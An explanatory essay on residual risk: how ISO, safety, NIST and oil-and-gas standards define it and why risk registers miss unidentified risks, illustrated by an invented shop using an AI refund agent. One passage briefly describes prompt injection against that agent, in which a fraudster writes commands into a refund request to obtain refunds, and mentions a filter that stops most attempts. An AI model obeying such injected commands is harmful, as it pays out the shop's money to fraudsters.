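# Residual risk: what remains after treatment, and whether unidentified risk can be managed

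## What are the steps of risk management, and where does residual risk arise?

Risk management is the work an organisation does to find out what could upset its plans, decide how much of that risk it can accept, and act on the rest. The steps are much the same everywhere, from banks and hospitals to railways and software companies. Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment, the step in which the organisation acts on the risks it has found.

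A common reference for the steps is ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. It wrote the document for any organisation and any type of risk, so the text is short and general. The document is only guidance, and ISO does not allow its use for certification. ISO confirmed the 2018 text in 2023 and has since begun a third edition. Comments on the committee draft closed on 1 March 2026. A companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, defines the terms and is identical to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022).

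### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An objective is a result the organisation wants. Uncertainty is a partial or complete lack of information. An effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be positive or negative. For example, a shop that budgets a sum for refunds carries risk because it may pay more or less than that sum.

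Safety engineers define risk more narrowly. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical standards, publish *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so a beneficial outcome cannot be a risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm. ISO/IEC confirmed the guide in July 2025, so both definitions of risk are current.

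The difference matters when, for example, a factory insures itself against claims from injured workers. The factory has treated its risk in ISO 31000's sense, because the standard counts sharing a risk with another party as a treatment, but its workers are as likely to be injured as before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) deals with this problem in applying the standards to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It takes the order of the steps from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for their content. It also replaces ISO's term "treatment" with "mitigation" to exclude options such as transferring or accepting a risk, which do not reduce the harm. If those options count, a company could report a lower residual risk while the public remained in the same danger. People who are told that a system's residual risk is low therefore have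 reason to ask which sense is meant and whose losses are included.

### The steps, with an example

In an invented example, an online shop puts an AI agent in charge of customer refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the shop owes anything and, if so, sends the money. The figures used with this example are also invented, and are rounder than real ones would be.

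The organisation first reviews its context, which includes its objectives, its legal duties, its surroundings and the views of the people it affects. From this it sets a scope, which defines what the exercise covers, and risk criteria, which it will use to judge whether a risk matters. ISO says the organisation should also decide at this stage how to measure likelihood and consequences, and how to account for combinations of risks. The shop's managers set the scope at one year of refund requests that arrive by chat. Their criterion is that no single risk may have an expected cost above $75,000 a year. ISO recommends setting criteria at the start of the assessment and reviewing them continually. Setting them first is sensible because managers who have already seen the estimates can always choose a threshold that the estimates meet.

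The next step is risk identification, which means finding, recognising and describing risks. It draws on past records, theoretical analysis, expert opinion and stakeholders' needs. Most organisations keep the resulting list in a risk register. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses ISO's definition of a risk register as a "record of information about identified risks". The NSW Government's *Risk Management Process*, a handbook for public agencies in New South Wales, suggests compiling the list either by having each division review its own activities, perhaps in a workshop, or by having a special team review the whole agency.

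NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) gives a more exact method for cybersecurity. Each risk description has four parts: something of value, a threat to it, a weakness that lets the threat through, and the consequence if it does. For the refund agent, the thing of value might be the shop's money. The threat is a fraudster who writes commands into a refund request, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The weakness is that the agent receives the customer's words and the shop's instructions as one stream of text and can mistake the first for the second. The consequence is a refund for goods that nobody bought.

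The shop's staff identify three risks in their workshop. Customers may falsely claim that a parcel never arrived. The agent may misread an order and refund too much. Fraudsters may try prompt injection.

Risk analysis takes each risk on the list and works out how large it is. ISO accepts words ("likely", "severe") as well as numbers. Where there are numbers, the usual measure is the likelihood multiplied by the impact, which NIST calls exposure. The shop counts events per year and multiplies by the average loss:

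- False claims: 10,000 a year at $50 each, or $500,000.
- Overpayments: 15,000 a year at $20 each, or $300,000.
- Prompt injection: 400 successful attacks a year at $500 each, or $200,000.

Expected losses of this kind can be added up, even if the risks are connected, as long as nobody counts the same loss twice. The total is $1,000,000 a year.

An expected loss doesn't show how likely or how large the individual losses are. A one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing $50 million also comes to $500,000 a year, but it is a different problem from 10,000 small frauds. ISO warns that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and that combining techniques generally gives more insight. The refund agent's three risks are easy to quantify because the losses are small and frequent, with plenty of records to count.

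Risk evaluation then compares the results of the analysis with the criteria to decide what to do next. ISO lists five possible decisions: do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse more, keep the existing controls, or reconsider the objectives. In reconsidering its objectives, the shop could decide that it does not want an AI agent handing out money at all. But its managers do want one, and all three risks are well above $75,000, so they move on to treatment.

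### Where residual risk arises

Risk treatment is any process that modifies risk. ISO's options allow an organisation to avoid the risk by dropping the activity, remove its source, change its likelihood or consequences, or share it through contracts or insurance. The organisation can also take on more risk to pursue an opportunity, or retain the risk by informed decision, so a risk can be "treated" without getting any smaller. ISO/IEC Guide 51 has no equivalent to retention, because its risk reduction measures have to eliminate hazards or reduce risks. It ranks safer design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user last, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions.

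The measures themselves are called controls. The shop picks one for each risk.

It uses human review against false claims. An employee checks the courier's records before the agent may refund a parcel as missing, which catches nine false claims in ten and leaves 1,000 a year. It uses a permission limit against overpayments, so the payment system rejects any refund larger than the order price. The agent still makes its 15,000 mistakes, but the large ones no longer go through, and the average loss drops from $20 to $4. A filter against prompt injection scans incoming messages for text resembling commands. It stops four attacks in five, which leaves 80. The review and the filter reduce the likelihood of a loss, and the permission limit reduces its size.

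The register now looks like this:

| Identified risk | Expected yearly loss before controls | Control | Expected yearly loss after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims of missing parcels | $500,000 | Human review | $50,000 |
| Overpayment by the agent | $300,000 | Permission limit | $60,000 |
| Prompt injection | $200,000 | Filter | $40,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | | $150,000 |

The total has fallen by $850,000, or 85%, and each of the three risks is now under the $75,000 limit.

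Residual risk appears in the right-hand column. ISO describes treatment as a loop in which the organisation chooses an option, carries it out, assesses how well it worked, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treats it again if it isn't. Residual risk is the risk the organisation is judging at the fourth step. ISO says decision-makers should know the nature and extent of this risk, and the organisation should document it and keep it under review.

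Not all organisations measure residual risk at the same stage. In the NSW Government handbook, the rating from likelihood and consequence tables is often called the "inherent" rating, and the "residual" rating is the level left once controls are in place. An agency uses the residual rating during evaluation to decide whether it needs more treatment. The "proposed" rating is the level the agency realistically expects once it has finished all the treatment it has planned. In those terms, the shop's $150,000 is a proposed rating until the three controls are running, and a residual rating afterwards. A company that reports the effect of controls it has only planned is reporting a forecast. Even for working controls, the figure is an estimate, and ISO notes that a control may not have the effect its owners intended or assumed.

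The organisation finds out by monitoring, which means collecting fresh data on the risks and controls and using it to correct the register, the controls or the process itself. NIST recommends key risk indicators, which are measurements with a threshold fixed in advance. The shop might count the false claims it discovers after paying them. If the register is right, there should be about 83 a month, and several months at 200 would mean that human review is catching far fewer than nine in ten. Throughout all the steps, the organisation also consults the people concerned and records the results.

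### The register limits every later step

Each step after identification uses the output of the step before it. The shop analysed the risks its staff had listed, evaluated the ones it had analysed, and chose controls for the ones that failed the evaluation. The shop has an indicator on false claims because false claims are in the register. If a risk was not on the list, nobody at the shop estimated it, compared it with the $75,000 limit or chose a control for it.

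The committee draft that ISO (2007) circulated while preparing the standard warns that a risk missed at the identification stage "is excluded from further analysis". The first published edition, ISO (2009), kept the warning in slightly different words and gave it as the reason why comprehensive identification is "critical". The 2018 edition drops the sentence. This looks like part of the streamlining that ISO names among that edition's main changes, since identification still comes before analysis and analysis still feeds evaluation. A risk missed at identification therefore still goes unanalysed.

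The safety field has the same limit, which is part of its definition of "safe". ISO/IEC defines the word as being protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", and says the public often misunderstands it to mean protected from all hazards. The procedure in Guide 51 is to identify each hazard, estimate and evaluate the risk from the hazards identified, and reduce that risk until it is tolerable. In cybersecurity, NIST's assessment continues until the organisation has evaluated all its information and technology for risk from "currently understood threats and vulnerabilities".

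The risk management process is meant to be repeated, so the list of identified risks can grow, and in a well-run organisation it does. ISO says that people often present the steps as a sequence but that in practice they are iterative. Circumstances change, monitoring reveals new information, and treatment can itself introduce new risks that need managing. But a new risk still has to get onto the list before anyone can estimate or treat it, and organisations make decisions in the meantime. Organisations also vary in how much work they put into the list. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations working with frontier AI do not systematically enumerate the ways people might misuse their systems.

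When the shop's managers switch the agent on, their register has three rows totaling $150,000. The 85% is the fall in the sum of those rows. ISO defines residual risk more broadly, as whatever risk remains after treatment, whether or not it has a row in the register.

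## How do standards define residual risk, and where did the wording come from?

The broad definition of residual risk, entry 3.3.38 in ISO's vocabulary (ISO 31073:2022), is "risk remaining after risk treatment". The entry's two notes add that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk" and "can also be known as 'retained risk'".

Under the note on unidentified risk, the refund agent's residual risk can be higher than the figure in the shop's register. The register lists a yearly loss of $150,000 after controls. Suppose thieves also break into customers' accounts and have refunds sent to their own cards, at an expected cost of $100,000 a year, and nobody at the shop has thought of this. The residual risk in ISO's sense is then $250,000 a year, and the managers know of only $150,000 of it.

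### What a note to an entry does

ISO and IEC drafting rules separate a definition from the notes under it. A definition must be able to replace its term in a sentence, while a note gives extra information about the term or how to use it. ISO made such a substitution when it revised the vocabulary in 2022. Risk tolerance had been defined as the readiness to bear the "risk after risk treatment", and ISO replaced those words with "residual risk".

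So the note on unidentified risk doesn't widen the definition. If ISO deleted the note, the agent's residual risk would still be $250,000, because ISO's definition of risk doesn't require anyone to have found the risk. The note guards against the misreading that residual risk includes only identified risks, which is easy to make because those are the risks people discuss during treatment.

Under the note in ISO 31073, residual risk can include unidentified risk, but ISO doesn't indicate how much to expect. ISO 31073 is also only a vocabulary, so the note doesn't oblige a company to look for unidentified risk or mention it in a report. Another note gives "retained risk" as an alternative name for residual risk, though the term is odd for a risk that nobody knows about.

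Writers often quote the definition without its notes and so repeat the misreading. Help Net Security's *Why is residual risk so important?*, an explanation for users of the security standard ISO 27001, quotes only the definition, then describes residual risks as what is left of the risks an organisation has identified and treated. Most people would understand the phrase that way, but this reading leaves out the $100,000.

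### From 2002 to 2022

The definition goes back at least to ISO/IEC Guide 73, a vocabulary for people who write standards. It was published on 27 June 2002, according to the catalogue of the IEC (2002). The guide's introduction lists residual risk last among eleven terms for treatment and control. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2005), the first edition of ISO/IEC 27001, quotes the entry as "the risk remaining after risk treatment". That standard takes seven definitions from the guide but none of the guide's notes, so the 2002 entry may have had notes that the standard left out.

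The wording had a slightly different meaning in 2002, because ISO and IEC then defined "risk" as a combination of the probability of an event and its consequence. This definition covered unidentified risk without drawing attention to it, since an event that nobody has thought of still has a probability and a consequence.

ISO (2007) circulated a committee draft of a new edition on 15 June 2007. The draft redefined risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and defined uncertainty as a lack of information about a future event, its consequence or its likelihood. A note added that the nature, likelihood and consequence of an event may not be fully knowable. The draft already contains both notes on residual risk. ISO gave no reason for them there, but they suit the new definition of risk, because an organisation that lacks information about the future has probably left some risks out of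 its register.

Since the draft, ISO has changed one word in each note, from "may" to "can". This was probably a matter of style. ISO's drafting rules keep "may" for permission and use "can" for possibility, and ISO made the same change in other entries. For example, "An effect may be positive" in the draft is "It can be positive" in the current vocabulary. Still, "can" is the better word, because a reader could take "may contain unidentified risk" as permission to leave risks unidentified.

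ISO also dropped two terms from the draft that would have been useful. "Absolute risk" meant the level of risk without taking existing controls into account, and "managed risk" meant the level with them taken into account. For the refund agent, these are the register's totals of $1,000,000 and $150,000. If ISO had kept "managed risk" for the $150,000, it could have reserved "residual risk" for everything that remains, including the thefts nobody has thought of.

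Even the draft wasn't consistent about this. In a note on heat maps, which are charts of an organisation's main risks, ISO suggested plotting "the residual risks, when response measures are in place". Only identified risks can be plotted. The 2022 vocabulary has neither "absolute risk" nor "managed risk", so people use "residual risk" both for the figure in the register and for the risk that actually remains, which causes much of the confusion about the term.

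ISO published the finished vocabulary as ISO Guide 73:2009. IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk*, a page of the drilling industry's glossary that lists eight definitions, reproduces the 2009 entry, including both notes and the word "can". The same page shows that ISO and IEC copied the definition and notes into ISO/IEC 27000:2014, their vocabulary for information security. ISO 31073 replaced the guide in 2022, and ISS, Serbia's standards institute, dates the guide's withdrawal to 2 November 2023. ISO usually marked entries it changed for the 2022 edition as "modified", but the entry on residual risk has no such mark.

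### Safety standards

In the 2002 guide, ISO and IEC told readers to use Guide 51's definitions for all safety-related matters. In the 2022 vocabulary, ISO prefers its own definitions for the risks organisations face but accepts that a discipline may need to replace them with its own, and safety engineers have kept theirs.

*Residual risk* (2013), an entry in IEC's online dictionary Electropedia, defines the term as "risk remaining after protective measures have been taken", adapted from the 1999 edition of Guide 51. The 2014 edition of Guide 51 replaced "protective measures" with "risk reduction measures". ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses "risk control measures".

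These variations are small, but they all differ from ISO 31073 in what can count as a measure. For example, insurance can lower residual risk under ISO's definition but not under the others.

None of the safety definitions limits residual risk to identified hazards. The word "risk" has no qualifier in them, so read literally, they include unidentified risk. In practice, the residual risk in a safety engineer's report is what remains of the risk from the listed hazards. Without a note like ISO's, readers can't tell from the definition that the report leaves out unidentified risk.

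ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to evaluate the overall residual risk of the whole device after dealing with each risk. The EU AI Act also distinguishes between individual and overall residual risk. The overall evaluation catches a device with many small remaining risks that are acceptable individually but too great together. It doesn't by itself identify new hazards.

According to Electropedia, IEC Guide 116, which covers low-voltage equipment, distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's protective measures from the residual risk after the user has put all the remaining measures in place. If a software company had sold the shop its refund agent with the prompt-injection filter built in, and the shop had added the human review and the permission limit, the expected loss from the three listed risks would have been $840,000 a year on delivery and $150,000 after the shop's own controls.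 Both figures are residual risk, so a seller's figure is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know whose controls it includes. If the seller has assumed, without saying so, that every customer will add human review, a customer who doesn't add it faces a much larger risk than the seller's figure suggests.

### Security, oil and gas, and business continuity

The *residual risk* page of NIST's security glossary gives three definitions from different publications. The first two define it as the "portion of risk" remaining after security measures are applied and the portion remaining after controls or countermeasures are applied. The third defines it as the risk that remains after risk responses "have been documented and performed".

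Like the safety standards, these definitions don't qualify "risk", so they don't exclude unidentified risk. But "portion" suggests a percentage, which requires a starting total. The shop's 15% is $150,000 out of the $1,000,000 on its list. Adding the thefts to both amounts would give $250,000 out of $1,100,000, or about 23%. The shop can't calculate the 23%, and its 15% looks more exact than it is.

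NIST also defines "actual residual risk". OpenSSF's *Residual Risk*, from a glossary for open-source software security, quotes the definition as the risk that remains after management "has taken action to alter its severity". Managers presumably know about a risk if they act to alter its severity, so this definition seems to exclude the thefts.

The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) excludes unassessed risks from residual risk. Its 2014 framework for managing operations, which the IADC Lexicon quotes, defines residual risk as the "amount of assessed risk that remains" after the controls are fully implemented. Nobody at the shop has assessed the thefts, so under this definition they don't count toward its residual risk, which is $150,000.

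This definition is useful because it is the only one of these under which a company can calculate its whole residual risk and an auditor can check the result against the register. The word "assessed" also makes the definition's limit explicit. But if the company reports the figure externally as "residual risk" and leaves "assessed" in a glossary, readers may not realize that the figure excludes risks nobody has assessed.

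An earlier report from the same association, on the upkeep of oil and gas installations, also restricts the term. It defined residual risk in 2008 as the risk that remains when a barrier, or a combination of barriers, "operates as intended". This excludes the risk from a barrier breaking down, even if it is known to break down regularly. For example, the shop's filter leaves an expected loss of $40,000 a year from prompt injection when it works. If it is out of service for one month in twelve and all the attacks get through in that month, the expected yearly loss rises to about $53,000. The 2008 definition leaves out the extra $13,000, even though it comes from an identified risk.

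BCMpedia's *Residual Risk*, a page on the wiki of an institute that trains business continuity managers, roughly reverses IOGP's definition. It defines the term as the remaining risk that "cannot be defined in more detail" after an assessment has dealt with all conceivable quantified risks. The shop's $150,000 wouldn't count, because it has been worked out in detail, while something like the unnoticed thefts might be the only residual risk. The definition is unusual, and the page also has a note closer to the ordinary meaning. But two companies could each follow a published definition and report amounts that don't overlap.

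### Two definitions in NIST's AI framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI systems. NIST is now revising it. The current version gives two different definitions of residual risk.

NIST's opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", citing ISO Guide 73 but omitting its notes. It adds that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". NIST wants providers to document residual risk because doing so makes them consider the risks of deployment fully and informs users about what could go wrong. ISO starts from the objectives of the organisation doing the assessment, although those are supposed to relate to other people's needs as well. NIST uses ISO's wording but shifts the emphasis to risks that fall on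 people outside the organisation.

The other definition is in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists outcomes for organisations to aim for. Under item MANAGE 1.4, they should document negative residual risks, "defined as the sum of all unmitigated risks", to end users and "downstream acquirers", such as a business that buys the system. NIST doesn't explain how this definition fits with ISO's.

By "unmitigated" risk, NIST probably meant the part of each risk that is left after mitigation. The literal meaning, a risk that nobody has done anything about, is implausible here. All three of the shop's listed risks have a control, so the sum would consist of the thefts alone, which the shop cannot document because it doesn't know about them. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2010 lexicon, which IADC Lexicon also quotes, gives "unmitigated risk" as a synonym for residual risk. Its example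 is a site where extra patrols make trespassing less likely but the exterior doors are still unlocked.

On that reading, the sum for the refund agent is $250,000, because "all" includes risks nobody has found, but the shop can still only write down $150,000. A sum also needs a number for every item. In MEASURE 1.1, NIST itself expects that organisations will be unable to measure some risks, and asks them to document those. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt NIST's framework for developers of large models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They similarly advise tracking important identified risks even if there is no way yet to measure them. A developer can list such a risk but can't add it to a total, so a documented "sum of all unmitigated risks" is likely to omit some risks that the developer knows about, as well as the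 ones it doesn't.

NIST asks organisations to identify and track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks" (MEASURE 3.1) and to have procedures for dealing with a previously unknown risk "when it is identified" (MANAGE 2.3). Both help once a risk has come to light. MEASURE 2.6 applies earlier, because it calls for a demonstration that the system to be deployed is safe and that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". If residual risk means what is left of the documented risks, the shop can try to demonstrate this from its register. Under ISO's definition, the shop also has to address risks that aren't in the register, and MEASURE 2.6 gives no method for that.

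ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. Neither replaces ISO's general definition of residual risk, so that broad definition is the sensible default for both. Many companies will use these standards together with NIST's framework, and NIST publishes tables to help them. One table matches the framework's MANAGE function to the clause on risk treatment in ISO/IEC 23894, and a similar table covers the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. A company that works through the tables could easily end up with ISO's definition of residual risk in one document and NIST's "sum of all unmitigated risks" in the next.

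### What a reader can conclude from a reported figure

The table compares the definitions by their wording. "All" means that the text has no restriction to identified or assessed risks.

| Definition | Remaining after what | Which risk counts | Whose risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31073 | Risk treatment, which can include insurance or an informed decision to retain | All; a note mentions unidentified risk | The organisation's, relative to its objectives |
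| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Protective measures (1999) or risk reduction measures (2014) | All | People, property and the environment |
| IEC Guide 116 | The designer's measures, or all measures including the user's | All | People, property and the environment |
| ISO 14971 | Risk control measures | All | People, property and the environment |
| NIST security glossary | Security measures, controls or risk responses | All | Not stated |
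| IOGP, 2014 | Fully implemented controls | Assessed risk only | Not stated |
| IOGP, 2008 | Barriers that work as intended | All, except risk from barrier failure | Not stated |
| BCMpedia | Analysis of all conceivable quantified risks | Only what nobody can define further | Not stated |
| NIST AI framework, opening chapter | Risk treatment | All; no note | End users, affected individuals and communities |
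| NIST AI framework, MANAGE 1.4 | Mitigation | "All unmitigated risks", though organisations can document only those they know | Buyers and end users |

Most of the definitions include unidentified risk only because they do not exclude it, but ISO 31073 and the standards that copy its notes mention it. Among the rest, the 2014 IOGP definition most clearly excludes it.

Suppose the shop reports that "the agent's residual risk is $150,000 a year." Under IOGP's 2014 definition, the statement is correct if the shop estimated its three risks well. Discovering the thefts a month later wouldn't make it false, because nobody had assessed them. Under ISO's definition, the figure was already $100,000 too low on the day the shop published it, even though the shop made no mistake about any risk on its list.

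The "whose risk" column can matter as much. Suppose the agent sometimes blames a courier for a parcel that a customer has falsely reported missing, and the courier loses work. The shop loses nothing, so a register of its losses may well omit this harm. The courier neither bought the agent nor uses it, so MANAGE 1.4 doesn't clearly cover the harm either. The same framework's opening chapter does cover it, because the courier is an affected individual.

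The shop could avoid most of these problems without settling on a definition. It could write that its three identified risks have an expected cost to the shop of $150,000 a year with the controls working, and that it has made no estimate of risks it hasn't identified or of losses to other people.

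## How can the risk that remains include risks nobody has identified?

The account thefts belong to the shop's residual risk, although nobody there has thought of them, because of what ISO means by uncertainty.

In a note, ISO calls uncertainty the "root source of risk" and says it means any deficiency of information that matters to the objectives. The shop wants to pay refunds only to people it owes, but it doesn't know that thieves can get into its customers' accounts. That missing information matters to its objective, so the shop has a risk even if nobody there has noticed it. ISO's definition of risk identification also fits this reading, because it includes "finding" risks, and people can only find what already exists.

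None of the shop's controls targets the thefts. A control meant for something else might reduce them by luck, and scrapping the agent would end every risk that comes from using it, including unlisted ones. Otherwise the thefts cost as much after treatment as before, so they are part of the residual risk.

The argument shows only that residual risk can include unidentified risk. A company might have identified all its risks, but it couldn't tell from its risk register whether it had.

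### The remaining risk as a sum

The actual remaining risk, R, has four parts:

R = L + E + N + T

- L is the register's estimate of what is left of the listed risks.
- E is the error in that estimate. It is positive if the staff were too optimistic and negative if they were too pessimistic.
- N is what is left of the risks that nobody listed.
- T is the risk that the treatment itself created and that nobody has added to the register.

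Only L appears in the register.

For the shop, L is $150,000 a year. Suppose the staff estimated their three risks exactly, so E is zero. The account thefts cost $100,000 a year. Another unlisted risk, in which the warehouse system automatically replaces a parcel the courier has recorded as lost and the agent then refunds the same customer, costs $150,000 a year. The three controls don't help with either risk, so N is $250,000. Human review also drives away some honest customers, who get tired of waiting while an employee checks the courier's records. The lost profit, T, is $50,000 a year.

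| Part of the risk | Before controls | After controls | In the register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed risks, as estimated (L) | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Error in the estimates (E) | $0 | $0 | No |
| Risks nobody listed (N) | $250,000 | $250,000 | No |
| Risk created by treatment (T) | $0 | $50,000 | No |
| Actual risk (R) | $1,250,000 | $450,000 | |

The actual risk has fallen by $800,000, or 64%, compared with 85% in the register. The remaining risk is three times the register's figure, even though every number in the register is correct.

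The controls also raise unlisted risk from 20% of the total to two-thirds, because the shop reduced only the risks it knew about. If the controls on all three listed risks were perfect, the register would total zero, but the shop would still face $300,000 a year in unlisted risk. So the better an organisation treats its listed risks, the smaller the share of its remaining risk that the register covers.

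Managers usually see only L. The glossary of the US aviation regulator's *System Safety Handbook* (FAA, 2000) defines acceptable risk as the residual risk after controls on hazards "that have been identified and communicated to management for acceptance". Under that definition, the shop's managers could accept a risk of $150,000 while being exposed to $450,000.

Expected losses add up in this simple way, but probabilities of failure don't, because a known cause and an unknown cause can both occur in the same period. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, give the corresponding formula for engineered systems such as spacecraft:

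P(total) = P(known) + P(unknown) − P(known) × P(unknown)

If known causes have a 10% chance of destroying a spacecraft and unknown causes have a 20% chance, the total is 28%, because simply adding the two would count the 2% chance that both occur twice. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of cause are independent. Everett and Dezfuli think this is reasonable, since engineers have usually studied the known causes well enough to notice anything related to them. They also define a completeness factor, the share of the total probability that comes from known causes, which here is 10/28, or about 36%.

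### How risks go missing

A risk is strictly unidentified only if nobody has found or described it. Some of the gap between a register and the actual risk comes instead from listed risks with wrong figures. Staff can correct those figures by examining the existing entries more closely, but they can't do this for an unidentified risk because it has no entry.

The account thefts are strictly unidentified, because nobody at the workshop thought of them. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) list conditions in which engineers miss risks, including new technology, designs that go beyond the designers' experience, and pressure to meet schedules and budgets. Part of their evidence is the failure record of early rockets. The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time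 pressure, at first failed about ten times as often as their known risks would explain. The American Delta, which reused an older rocket's parts but replaced the unreliable ones, had almost no excess failures. The comparison fits their explanation, but it covers only a few rocket families, and they inferred the level of known risk from the flight record, not from assessments made at the time.

Other risks are in the register but are underestimated. If a successful prompt injection costs the shop $1,000 on average rather than the $500 its staff assumed, the 80 attacks that get past the filter cost $80,000 a year, and E is $40,000. Benjamin and colleagues call such risks underappreciated. One of their examples is an operator who skips a step in a procedure. Analysts had long included such mistakes in their models, but they misjudged the probability until they began adjusting for working conditions.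 In one method, a constant shortage of time makes an error five times as likely. An underappreciated risk has already been identified, so ISO's note doesn't cover it. Benjamin and colleagues count unknown and underappreciated risks together, so their figures overstate unidentified risk if read as a measure of it alone.

The estimate for an identified risk will also be too low if a control works less well than its owners assumed. If human review catches eight false claims in ten instead of the expected nine, 2,000 get through each year instead of 1,000, and the annual loss is $100,000 instead of $50,000. The reason may be something nobody has identified, such as fraudsters having learned which courier keeps the worst records.

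Treatment can create a risk that nobody expects. Benjamin and colleagues describe how NASA, to comply with a federal directive, stopped using Freon, a refrigerant gas, to apply insulating foam to the Space Shuttle's external fuel tank. Far more debris then struck the spacecraft during launch, and a later reconstruction estimated that the risk of losing the crew had risen by about 80%. Such risks are unidentified only if nobody foresees them. If the shop's staff had expected customers to resent the wait, they could have added a row for it, and the $50,000 would be in L instead of T.

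Customers are compensated twice for lost parcels because the warehouse system is designed to replace them and the agent is designed to refund them. Staff who examined each system separately would find nothing wrong, and human review doesn't help because the courier's records confirm that the parcel is lost. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the usual risk models are good at finding failures that spread through connections the engineers designed, but poor at finding interactions that have little to do with those connections. Tests of separate subsystems also tend to miss these interactions. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation's software used metric units while another organisation entered data in imperial units. An interaction like this is an unidentified risk until somebody describes the combination, even if both parts are already in the register.

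Finally, the system or its surroundings can change after the assessment. Suppose the shop starts to sell gift cards six months later, and fraudsters buy them with stolen credit cards and ask the agent for refunds in cash. This risk didn't exist at the time of the workshop, but it is unidentified from the day the gift cards go on sale until somebody notices it, so it belongs in N. If a change only makes a listed risk larger, for example because prompt injection becomes more common, the increase belongs in E.

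### Why "inherent risk minus controls" can't reveal the gap

Organizations commonly calculate residual risk by subtracting the effect of controls from the inherent risk, meaning the risk before controls. ISO's vocabulary has no entry for "inherent risk", but the term is common in practice. For the shop, the calculation is $1,000,000 − $850,000 = $150,000.

Unlisted risks are not included in the first number, and they are not included in the second because no control acts on them. The answer is therefore $150,000 whether the unlisted risks amount to nothing or to $10 million a year. An auditor who checked every row, tested every control and redid the sum would still get $150,000.

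The formula would give the wrong answer even if the shop somehow knew that its inherent risk was $1,250,000. Subtracting $850,000 would give $400,000, which is $50,000 too low, because the formula assumes that controls only remove risk and omits the risk they add.

Evidence of the gap has to come from outside the register, and the shop's accounts might supply it. If the agent wrongly pays out $400,000 in a year when the register's estimate was $150,000, the managers will know that something is missing or badly estimated, though not what. This works for the shop because its losses are small and frequent, but the risk of a rare disaster can go decades without showing up in the accounts.

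### Completeness uncertainty

Nuclear power has few accidents to learn from, and its analysts rely on probabilistic risk assessment. An analyst lists the events that could start an accident, traces how the plant's equipment and operators could then succeed or fail, and combines the probabilities into a result, such as how often the reactor core is likely to be damaged. The result covers only the accidents that the analyst included in the model.

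The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) covers how far to trust the results of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). It separates randomness in events, such as when a pump happens to fail, from three kinds of gaps in the analysts' knowledge. Parameter uncertainty is about the numbers that go into the model, such as the pump's failure rate. Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as a seal's behavior when it loses cooling. Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that aren't in the model.

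Some of those contributors are known. A plant may have no earthquake model, or its analysts may have left out accidents during shutdown. Others are missing because nobody has recognised that they could exist. Both kinds make the calculated risk incomplete, but analysts can deal directly only with the known kind. They can extend the model, or they can use a bounding analysis, which relies on deliberately pessimistic assumptions to show that the missing item is too small to matter. For example, the shop's agent might also handle $30,000 of refunds a year by email, which the shop had left out of its scope. The staff could reason that wrongly paid email refunds can't exceed $30,000 a year. They couldn't limit their estimate of the account thefts this way without first thinking of the thefts. Drouin and colleagues say this approach works only for sources of incompleteness "that are known to exist".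 For unknown sources, they turn to other methods, such as safety margins.

Parameter uncertainty is the easiest of the three to report, but reporting it can give a false sense of security. The shop might publish its figure as "$150,000, with a likely range of $120,000 to $190,000". The actual figure of $450,000 is far outside that range, because the range covers only doubts about the three listed risks. Everett and Dezfuli make this complaint about the uncertainty ranges that spacecraft analysts give to decision-makers.

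The record of nuclear accidents suggests that the risk missing from an assessment can be large. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full assessment of this kind, predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of operation by a US commercial reactor. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one in 5,000, or four times the predicted rate. They attribute only Fukushima to a risk that analysts already knew. The Three Mile Island accident became a core melt mainly because the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment, which the study's estimate didn't take into account. The Chernobyl accident began with operator actions outside the scope of existing analyses. Without those two, the rate is one in 15,000, which is close to the prediction. The study's estimate may therefore have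 been roughly right for the risks it included but far too low overall.

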